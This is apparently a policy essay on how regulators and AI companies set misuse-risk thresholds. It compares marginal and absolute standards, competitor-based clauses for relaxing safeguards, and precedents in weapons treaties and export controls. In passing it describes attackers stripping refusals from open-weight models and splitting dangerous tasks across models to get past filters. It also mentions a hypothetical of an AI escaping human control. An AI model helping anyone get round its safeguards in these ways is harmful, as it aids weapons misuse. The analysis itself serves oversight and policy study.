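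New evidence about the world can also reverse a finding, because a threshold depends on assumptions about how much help is dangerous. If regulators expect ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths for each success, a limit of 2.5% corresponds to 250 expected deaths a year. If they later learn that there are twenty attempts a year, they would have to lower the limit to 1.25% to keep expected deaths at 250, and Model A would exceed it. If there were only five attempts, they could raise the limit to 5%, and Model B would pass.

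More data about the model can have the same effect if the rule is that the upper end of the confidence interval must be below the threshold, which is one of the options Raman and colleagues give. Suppose 20 of 1,000 volunteers succeed with Model A. The estimate is 2.0%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so A fails. If 100 of 5,000 succeed, the estimate is still 2.0%, but the interval narrows to about 1.6% to 2.4%, and A passes.

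| Finding about an unchanged model | What can reverse it | New finding | What has happened to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds marginal threshold | A better open-weight model | Within | It has risen |
| Within marginal threshold | The best model in the reference set is closed, and its developer withdraws it | Exceeds | It has fallen |
| Within marginal threshold | A new technique that helps this model more than its rivals, or a new model with complementary strengths | Exceeds | It has risen |
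| Within absolute threshold | Better elicitation, new tools or a new model with complementary strengths | Exceeds | It has risen, or was always higher than testers thought |
| Within absolute threshold | Evidence that attacks are more frequent or more deadly than assumed | Exceeds | It was higher than regulators thought |
| Exceeds absolute threshold | Better defences | Within | It has fallen |
| Exceeds absolute threshold | Evidence that attacks are rarer than assumed, or a larger trial that narrows the interval | Within | It was lower than regulators thought |
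| Exceeds limit on uplift over today's non-AI tools | Dangerous information spreads by other routes | Within | It has risen for attackers without the model |

Retesting a model against a rising baseline can replace a strict finding with a lenient one even though the danger has grown, because attackers have gained better tools. Reversals with other causes bring a finding closer to the actual danger, so they are a reason to date an absolute finding and repeat the test.

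### How small steps add up

Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, and each raises attackers' chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. None exceeds the marginal threshold, which is still 0.5 points, but together they raise the chance from 1.0% to 5.0%. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, expected deaths rise from 100 to 500 a year. An absolute threshold of 2.5% would have stopped the fourth release, which reaches 2.6%.

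Alaga and Chen argue in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that if developers move to baselines that include existing AI models, each new model may look safe compared with those models while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it is too high.

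The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model. The Forum is the companies' own association, which gives this acknowledgement some credibility. It also warns that a developer that keeps to the alternative, a static standard, may fall behind others with weaker safeguards. It does not choose between the two approaches.

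Raman and colleagues more bluntly call it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones, and warn of exponential growth in risk. Whether growth is exponential depends on how the rule is written. A limit in points lets the level rise by the same amount with each release, so ten steps of 0.4 points raise it from 1.0% to 5.0%. If the limit is a ratio, the increases compound. If each release could be 1.4 times as helpful as the last, the first step would still be 0.4 points, but the tenth release would reach about 29%. Raman and colleagues also mention growth in the number of releases each year, which would speed up the rise under either rule. They still find marginal risk useful for comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search.

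These warnings describe what could happen, and none is based on a measurement of accumulated harm. Such harm would be difficult to measure. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 1.0% to 1.4%, would need about 12,000 people in each group, and a trial for the last step, from 4.6% to 5.0%, would need about 45,000. Each of the ten developers could therefore honestly report no significant difference from the best existing model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this danger to boiling a frog, with absolute risk increasing across the industry undetected.

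The accumulation of risk also depends on defences staying the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that small marginal risks could add up to a substantial one, but points out that better defences and a more resilient society could keep risk low even as models improve. In the invented example, defences would have to stop four out of every five otherwise successful attacks to bring the success rate from 5.0% back to 1.0%.

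### What restricting one model achieves

Defenders of marginal thresholds can accept all of this and still ask what a regulator gains by restricting a model that is no better than a free alternative. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers an open model's net added risk minimal if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Restricting a model can also hinder beneficial research. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the biological skills that help an attacker are closely related to those used in drug discovery.

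This reply is strong for Model A in June. An attacker who loses A can download an equally good model, so restricting A helps only if the two models are more useful together than either is alone, or if some attackers don't know about the free model or can't easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider the first likely and the other two possible.

The reply is weaker for a model that passes the marginal test with a small lead. Model B is 0.3 points better than the best open-weight model. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths for each success, that lead adds 30 expected deaths a year. The model therefore does add risk, although a regulator might accept it in return for the model's benefits.

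The reply also does not justify the ten steps from 1.0% to 5.0%, because each release was better than anything freely available at the time. If regulators permitted only models no better than the best open-weight one, and every developer complied, the level could never rise. It rises because the rule allows a 0.5-point lead and because some developers ignore the rule. Measurement error has the same effect as an allowance, since a regulator who cannot detect a 0.4-point lead will permit the model.

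A marginal calculation also leaves out how an open-weight release affects the next decision. The sixth model gives attackers a 3.4% chance, and it passes because the fifth is already available at 3.0%. Without the fifth, the best open-weight model would be the fourth, at 2.6%, so the sixth would have a lead of 0.8 points and would fail. Blocking the fifth model would therefore have prevented more than the 0.4 points of danger it added, as long as later developers were subject to the same rule.

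Restricting one model changes less if the regulator has no authority over later developers. A small country that blocks the fifth release while other countries permit the sixth only delays the increase. A coalition that includes all ten developers' governments can hold the level at 2.2%, where it stood after the third release. The country and the coalition can use the same figures and correctly reach different conclusions about whether a restriction is worthwhile.

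An absolute threshold also causes problems once the baseline has passed it. By December, the best open-weight model is at 2.6%, and nobody can withdraw it. If the regulator bans every model above 2.5%, it bans closed models that refuse dangerous requests along with open-weight ones that don't, and pushes legitimate users towards the open-weight model already in circulation. Those users lose less if crossing the threshold requires safeguards instead of a ban, because they can keep using B for ordinary work.

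### Whether marginal risk is a legitimate concept

Some critics object to excusing a danger because others also create it. Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If a laboratory with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, it cannot excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless.

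The laboratory comparison is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't show that marginal risk is the wrong measure. Accidents at two laboratories are separate events, so the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to about 2%. Its marginal risk is about one percentage point, and it would fail a marginal test. But models that help with weapons are partly interchangeable, so an attacker who already has one good model gains less from a second. This is why a model's marginal risk can be so much smaller than its absolute risk.

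Krueger also objects that developers can keep each marginal increase small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A developer with a model 0.8 points ahead of the best open-weight one could release a weaker version at 0.4 points, wait a week, and then release the full model. Each release would add 0.4 points and pass a 0.5-point limit. Similarly, ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month together raise it by about 10%. A cap on the rate of increase would deal with this, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose one.

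Krueger also argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader replied with an example about AI that escapes human control. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to do so has a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with only two, so the third adds less than three points, far below a third of the total. Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, and said that it worked better for smaller risks.

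But the reader's example also shows a problem with letting every developer make this calculation. Each of the three can correctly say that its model adds only 2.9 points of danger when the other two are already available. Those contributions total 8.7 points, but the danger is 89%, so about 80 points are not attributed to any developer. Meta's critical threshold has the same gap, because neither of two equally dangerous models released in the same week would meet it.

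Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, so each could claim that its own conduct made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would not dispute this but would still hold all five liable, because they do not let each company treat the others' negligence as a given.

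Krueger also objects that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation, because it takes other developers' behaviour as given when they could agree to change it. That assumption is reasonable for a single company deciding about a single release, and it is correct for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It is much harder to defend for governments negotiating a common limit, because they are deciding what other developers will be allowed to release.

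## When a competitor's release is used to justify weaker safeguards

Several AI companies have written the reasoning that Krueger criticises into their safety frameworks, which allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks and found that at least six took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. These clauses mostly apply once a company has found its model dangerous and is deciding how well to protect it, whereas a marginal threshold affects whether the company treats the model as dangerous.

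### What the clauses permit

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it adopted a much broader exception and kept it until February 2026. OpenAI had no such clause in its 2023 framework and added one in April 2025.

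Google DeepMind has repeatedly changed what its safety framework says about competitors. The first version, from May 2024, did not mention their models. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting its protection of model weights if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, extends the comparison to decisions about public releases. In deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company may consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected.

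| | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Passed a threshold, or come close to passing it, without equivalent safeguards | Released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards |
| Proof required | The company must "rigorously confirm" it | None specified | None specified beyond the company's own risk assessment |
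| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | The company's own addition is small | The increase in likely harm is acceptable |
| Minimum level of safeguards | Above the rival's | None | None for releases; for weights, matching similar models can be enough |
| Publicity | Announce the change and share evidence of staying above the rival | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act | None tied to the comparison |

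OpenAI has the strictest written conditions, but its requirement to stay "more protective than the other AI developer" is easy to meet when the rival's model is open-weight. Users can remove that model's refusals, so almost any working filter on a closed model would be more protective. The limit on overall risk is then nearly the only constraint on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' dangerous models and their known safeguards. OpenAI must make a public announcement when it uses the clause, but not when it conducts this ordinary review. A rival's release could therefore influence what the group considers sufficient without the public hearing about it.

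Google DeepMind includes other companies' releases among its factors for assessing misuse risks, but not risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. This distinction is sensible because the latter risks add up across models, as with Krueger's careless laboratories. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by frontierrisk, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The comparison with competitors illustrates this problem, since outsiders may never learn how much it influenced a decision.

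### What Anthropic put in its clause's place

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the clause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That description fits the 2023 policy better than the October 2024 version, which already let the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor.

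The new policy is firmer on weapons in one respect, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse and makes no exception for competitors. But it no longer promises to hold back a future model until it has adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The criticism is fair, although the old promise already had an exception for this. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

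The new policy applies extra requirements when Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and cites the risk from others' models as part of its justification for going ahead. Anthropic must then report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. These procedural checks are stronger than those in the 2024 clause, but they set no minimum level of safeguards.

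### Whether anyone has used such a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has recently become stricter. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, classifies Astra as its first Critical model for cyber risk and requires stronger safeguards for it. Two months later, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met OpenAI's safety standards.

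OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is decent evidence that it has not used it. This is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, which can weigh a rival's safeguards as one factor among many. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss did not use the clause, because the model was below the High threshold and had no required safeguards to relax.

The clause may also change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework.

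### The companies' argument

Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without a dangerous model and 3% of the time with one. A competitor then releases a model that gives every attacker the 3% chance. If a company blocks every dangerous request to its own equally capable model, attackers will use the competitor's and still succeed 3% of the time. The company's safeguards no longer prevent any attacks, but they still burden the company and its honest customers.

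Safeguards can require a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. That monitoring applies across OpenAI's development process, so filters against weapons requests may need more or less. Filters also block some legitimate work, such as a biologist's question about a pathogen or a security engineer's request to test a flaw. If those people move to the less protected competitor, strict safeguards could increase use of the more dangerous service.

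Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and some of their influence over the industry.

That is a better argument against pausing than against keeping filters. A company that stops building models may lose its place at the frontier, while one that pays for monitoring can still compete, though with higher costs. It can also reduce the burden on legitimate users without giving attackers the same freedom, as Anthropic does by exempting some trusted users from its filters. Safeguards can also have commercial value. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and limit the damage to its reputation after an accident.

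The argument also assumes that the competitor's model really is an equal substitute, which a company would have to establish.

### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps. The company must determine that the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They note that the frameworks do not explain how companies carry out any of these steps.

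Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. With a competitor's closed model, testers also have to get past refusals, and they may see only the results the developer chose to publish. Developers have an incentive to make their models look impressive, and a company that believes an exaggerated claim would relax its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Companies could reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

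Safeguards are harder to see. A closed model may answer a dangerous question in a test because its developer relies on monitoring and bans the account an hour later. Developers keep some of these measures secret so that attackers cannot plan around them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. A company that looked only for its own methods would underestimate the competitor's protection.

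Both steps are easier if the competitor's model is open-weight. The company can retrain and test it, as OpenAI did with its own gpt-oss, and can assume that a skilled user will remove its refusals.

The remaining step requires defining a meaningful increase, but OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully", and Anthropic put none on its former term, "small". A company with an 80% chance of being right at each of three steps would get all three right only about half the time if its errors were independent. They may not be, because a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to overrate a competitor's capability and underrate that competitor's safeguards. Requiring "rigorous" confirmation helps only if someone without that interest can check it.

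### Three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same

Even a company that judged the competitor's model correctly could increase the danger by copying its safeguards. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same. Attackers must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

A simple formula combines these conditions. Let b be attackers' success rate without either model, u their rate with one of them, and v their rate with both. Let q be the share of attackers who know about the competitor's model and can use it. Assume that everyone can reach the company's own model, and that its safeguards block all dangerous use until the company removes them. Removing them then raises the average success rate by

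(1 − q) × (u − b) + q × (v − u)

The first part is the gain to attackers who did not have the competitor's model, and the second is the gain to those who now have both. The increase is zero only if every attacker already had the competitor's model and having both adds nothing. In the table, b is 1% and u is 3%, as in the earlier example.

| Situation | Share with the competitor's model | Success with both | Increase from removing safeguards |
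|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| A quarter have not heard of it | 75% | 3% | 0.5 points |
| All know of it, but 40% cannot use it | 60% | 3% | 0.8 points |
| All can use it, and the two models complement each other | 100% | 4% | 1.0 point |
| All three conditions fail to the same extent | 45% | 4% | 1.55 points |

In the bottom row, the average success rate rises from 1.9% to 3.45%, even though an equally dangerous model was already available. If the safeguards had stopped only half the attackers, the increase would be half as large.

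Most people who follow AI know the names of the main closed services, but they may not know which one will help with a weapon. That service's developer may not have published its results on dangerous tasks, and a way around its safeguards may circulate only in small groups. A criminal hacking group that shares tools and tips will probably find out which service helps, but somebody with no scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon may use the chatbot they already have. If that chatbot's developer has just relaxed its safeguards, the person gets help that they would not have looked for elsewhere.

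Information about open-weight models spreads more easily because their scores are public and people share altered copies that no longer refuse. But public scores may not show which model is best for a particular weapon, because rankings differ so much between biology tests.

OpenAI has promised to announce any relaxation of its safeguards. Attackers would learn from the announcement that a competitor's model is dangerous and poorly protected. This would make the awareness condition more likely to hold, but only by helping attackers find the model.

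Moving between two closed services usually takes a new account and a payment. The main obstacle is that the competitor can ban the user or improve its safeguards. An attacker might then return to the company that relaxed its own safeguards, and OpenAI's conditions do not require the company to restore them once the competitor improves.

An open-weight model cannot disappear in this way, but it can be harder to start using. Williams and colleagues suggest that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively costly. A hacking group can rent servers and may already have someone who can set up the model, so cyberattackers can often make the switch. A novice in biology may be unable to run a very large model. That obstacle shrinks if an outside company hosts the model on an ordinary website.

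**Complementarity.** Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely condition to hold. In a cyberattack, one closed model might be better at finding software flaws and another at carrying out a long plan, and an attacker could use each where it is stronger. In biology, a second model might spot a mistake in the first one's advice or interpret a photograph that the first misread.

If the competitor's model is open-weight, an attacker may already combine the two models, giving the closed one only the difficult parts of a task that look innocent, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Relaxing the closed model's safeguards would let the attacker ask it about the dangerous parts directly. The attacker would gain little if the open-weight model already handled those parts well, but a lot if it failed at them.

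The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the competitor's model is open-weight and the attackers are skilled hackers. These attackers probably know about the model and can run it, and the company can test it thoroughly, which leaves complementarity as the main doubt. The case is much weaker for novices seeking biological weapons, especially if the competitor's model is closed and might soon be better protected. The clauses do not distinguish between these cases. OpenAI's clause applies to a whole "capability area", so a finding based on what experts can already do could weaken the safeguards that stop novices.

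### How one company can lower the standard for all

Suppose five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. If the only rule were to stay above the weakest competitor, each of the five could drop to 21%, and the least careful company would have set the industry's standard. OpenAI's limit on overall risk ought to prevent this, but each company would apply such a limit only to its own decision. The last of the five would compare itself with an industry in which the other four had already relaxed their safeguards, so small increases in risk would accumulate unnoticed.

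Commercial pressure makes such a chain more likely, because a company that keeps its safeguards pays for them while its competitors cut prices or release sooner. The first company to lower its standards doesn't have to be reckless. Meta's framework lets it weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues suggest that this could lead Meta to release a model with lighter safeguards, and that other companies could then cite that release to justify reducing their own.

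Standards can also fall without any company deciding to be less careful than the rest. Suppose two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, and each underestimates the other's rate by ten percentage points. The first thinks the second blocks 80%, so it lowers its own rate to 81% to stay just ahead. The second then thinks the first blocks 71%, and lowers its rate to 72%. The first now thinks the second blocks 62%, and lowers its rate to 63%. Each still believes it is the more protective company. Sharing evidence about safeguards, as OpenAI promises to do, could stop this if the other company trusted the evidence.

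Anthropic's former clause could have started the process earlier, because it applied when a competitor was only "on track" to pass a threshold. A company could have relaxed its safeguards based on a forecast, and the competitor could then have cited that decision to justify releasing its own model with fewer protections.

Conditional promises can also raise standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original hope for a "race to the top", in which other developers would introduce similar policies. The company now promises that if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying its own models if necessary. But this applies only to models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, not to every model that could help with weapons. It also requires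 strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so the promise does not bind Anthropic if even one is careless. Anthropic separately promises a significant effort to match individual safeguards that a competitor has shown to be better and no more expensive, but it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Williams and colleagues think a race to weaker safeguards is possible unless a government or regulator can intervene. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards, which it says would help solve collective action problems and set agreed baselines for safeguards, and that it wants the discussion to include both open and closed models. A common minimum would remove the excuse that a competitor is doing less, at least among companies that have to follow it.

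### Liability when several companies contribute

A court might also reject a company's reasoning for relaxing its safeguards. Under the usual test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If two equally helpful models were available, each developer could argue that the attacker would have used the other one. Some courts would reject that defence, as in the asbestos case described earlier.

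The comparison fits best when an attacker has used both models and either would have been enough. It fits less well when the attacker used only one, because all the mines in the asbestos example exposed the worker, while an unused model contributed nothing to the attack. The developer of the model that did help would be arguing only that another model could have provided the same help, which seems a weaker excuse than the mines had. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the country and the type of claim.

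Using the clauses could weaken a company's legal position. A developer that rates its model as dangerous, installs safeguards and later weakens them will find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it has followed OpenAI's conditions, it will also have announced the decision publicly. A company therefore has a reason to avoid the clause, and to consider competitors in an internal review that it doesn't have to announce.

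## How weapons treaties and export controls treat what is already available

Arms suppliers argued that someone else would sell the same thing anyway long before AI companies cited their competitors. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons prohibit a state from helping another obtain such weapons, even if identical help is available elsewhere. Under export controls on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, a seller can argue that a restriction is pointless because the buyer has another supplier. The treaties therefore resemble an absolute threshold, while export controls are closer to a marginal one.

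### Treaties that forbid assistance

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers equipment designed to use such agents as weapons. Under Article III, members may not transfer any of this to "any recipient whatsoever", or "in any way" assist, encourage or induce others to make or acquire it.

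The UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the treaty's duty not to assist as covering help to "anyone". The treaty's wording, reproduced by the US National Academies, is narrower and lists only states, groups of states and international organisations. The ban on transfers could cover a transfer to a terrorist group, but the ban on assistance does not mention such groups. Article IV covers part of this gap by requiring members to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory.

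The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not have this gap, because Article I forbids members from assisting, encouraging or inducing "in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits (text published by the Federation of American Scientists).

Neither duty has an exception for help that others also offer. Suppose country A's government offers to build a nerve-agent plant for country B, which already has an equally good offer from country C. A's offer has zero marginal uplift because B can already get equivalent help from C, but A would still break the treaty by building the plant. If there were an exception for available help, A and C could each excuse their own help by citing the other's offer.

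The words "in any way" also set no minimum amount of help. The treaties define weapons by purpose, which keeps those words from covering every chemistry course or sale of a glass flask. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) also lists law enforcement and military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, and notes that the treaty encourages members to exchange scientific knowledge about peaceful chemistry.

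For example, a water company may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army puts it into shells.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and how closely inspectors monitor it. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and has the strictest rules. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make some plastics. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, and chlorine is on none of them. Widespread commercial use can therefore lead to lighter monitoring of a chemical, but using it as a weapon or helping someone else do so remains unlawful.

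An AI agreement modelled on these treaties would stop a developer from defending a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one. But the purpose test works poorly for AI models. Inspectors can partly infer a factory's purpose from what it makes and how much. Ten tonnes of a nerve agent, for example, is far more than medicine could require. A general-purpose model's weights are the same whether the user is designing a vaccine or a weapon, and most developers intend their models for peaceful use. A model deliberately retrained to help make weapons is an exception, because the training is evidence of purpose.

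It is also unclear whether a state "assists" a terrorist when a company on its territory releases a chatbot that turns out to be useful for weapons. The conventions bind states, and neither one defines assistance or sets a threshold for it. If any contribution counted, regardless of purpose, the ban would also cover textbooks and search engines. Negotiators who want to regulate general-purpose models would therefore have to decide how much help to prohibit.

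### The American test of foreign availability

US export law has a formal procedure for deciding whether foreign suppliers have made a restriction pointless. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, sets out the rules in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An exporter denied a licence on national security grounds can use the procedure to challenge the decision within 90 days. Any interested party can ask BIS at any time to remove the licence requirement, and the Secretary of Commerce can also start a review.

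A claim must meet four criteria. The last column of the table applies them to AI models that anyone can download, although the procedure was written for ordinary exports.

| Criterion | Meaning for exported goods | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Met once people can download the model |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Met by China's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but probably not by OpenAI's gpt-oss |
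| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US restriction ineffective | Met by a single copy |
| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, technology, performance, durability and anything else relevant to the reason for the control | Hard to establish, because models rank differently on different tests |

The quantity criterion is strict for physical goods. For listed countries, including Russia and China, the foreign supply must be large enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. If a weapons programme needs 100 machines and can buy only ten from non-American suppliers, refusing to sell it the other 90 still limits the programme.

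The quality criterion would improve many AI comparisons because it focuses on the features that led the government to control an item. A regulator would therefore compare models on weapons-related tasks, not general ability. Another clause in the same rules fits AI less well. After BIS removes controls on one item because of availability, it must also remove them from similar items that do not exceed it on the relevant technical measures. That is easy to apply to computers ranked by speed, but few AI models are worse than another model on every dangerous task.

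To check the exporter's claim, BIS asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for evidence. It can also use sales records, technical manuals and independent comparisons. If an outsider requested the review, the Secretary must decide within four months of its start. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse.

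If the President finds that removing the control would harm national security, he or she can keep it for six months and then extend it by up to twelve more. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, the US government must lift the control. The President can therefore refuse to accept a higher baseline for up to 18 months, but only while the government tries to lower it. OpenAI's clause about competitors has no such requirement. Anthropic's former clause came closer because it required the company to press the US government to act.

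An exporter who wins a challenge gets a licence only for the items, countries and quantities in the application. BIS adds that exporters may not use a series of these licences to supply a total amount that would defeat the control. A marginal threshold for AI that judged each release separately would have no such protection against small increases that add up.

The procedure applies only to controls imposed for national security. US law treats most controls on biological agents and chemical ingredients for weapons as foreign policy controls, so a finding of foreign availability would not automatically lift them. In 1996 the government moved certain encryption products from its munitions list to the ordinary export list. The rules exempt these products from mandatory reviews of foreign availability, so that foreign supply does not decide whether they stay controlled. Encryption software is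 arguably the closest of these goods to AI weights, since both are easy to copy.

Few exporters seem to use the procedure. In its paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, BIS expected only two respondents, each spending 255 hours on the paperwork.

### Availability in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, consider availability when they decide what to control. A dual-use item is a candidate if it is a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider whether the item is available outside the member states, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another international regime already covers it (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018).

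These criteria date from 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still includes them alongside lists that members amended in December 2025. The criteria have no weights or cut-offs, so members can keep an item on the list even if it is available elsewhere.

The baseline is what countries outside the group supply. Two members cannot each cite the other's exports as a reason to lift a control, because they could both agree to keep it. An AI agreement could use the same principle and ignore models that its own members can still restrict. The baseline would then depend on who joined. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but China does not, so an AI agreement with the same membership would have to count GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models as outside supply. If China joined, its future releases would not count.

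The criterion of clear specification is harder for AI to meet. Officials can write a rule about a machine tool's precision or a computer's speed, and an exporter can check a product against it before shipping. But measured uplift depends on the testers, the volunteers, the elicitation method and the baseline.

### How the United States kept raising its limit on computers

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export fast computers to certain countries, because those computers could help design nuclear weapons, break codes and simulate military aircraft. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so a fixed limit covered more and more of them. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing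 them instead.

The government didn't index its limits, but it raised them again and again.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | Raised from 195 to 2,000 | The definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | Exports to countries such as Russia and China |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group of countries |
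| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group of countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same group of countries |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted seven revisions between 1993 and 2002, and the table shows five of them. The limit rose almost a thousandfold over those years. From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit for civilian users in Russia and China doubled about every 15 months on average.

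The 1996 limits introduced four country tiers. Exports to close allies needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially banned. Most of the controversy was over the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), computer export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a customer was military or civilian, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

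### When a limit can still work

The 1996 revision relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study looked for the performance level below which controls no longer worked and compared it with the levels that important government uses required. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), examined whether three premises still held: some important security problems cannot be solved well without fast computers, countries of concern are able to use those computers for such problems, and the machines have features that make control possible.

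Their test can be written as a simple condition. Let U(t) be the highest performance that the government can no longer control at date t, and let M be the performance that an important military use requires. A licensing limit T can protect that use only if

U(t) ≤ T < M

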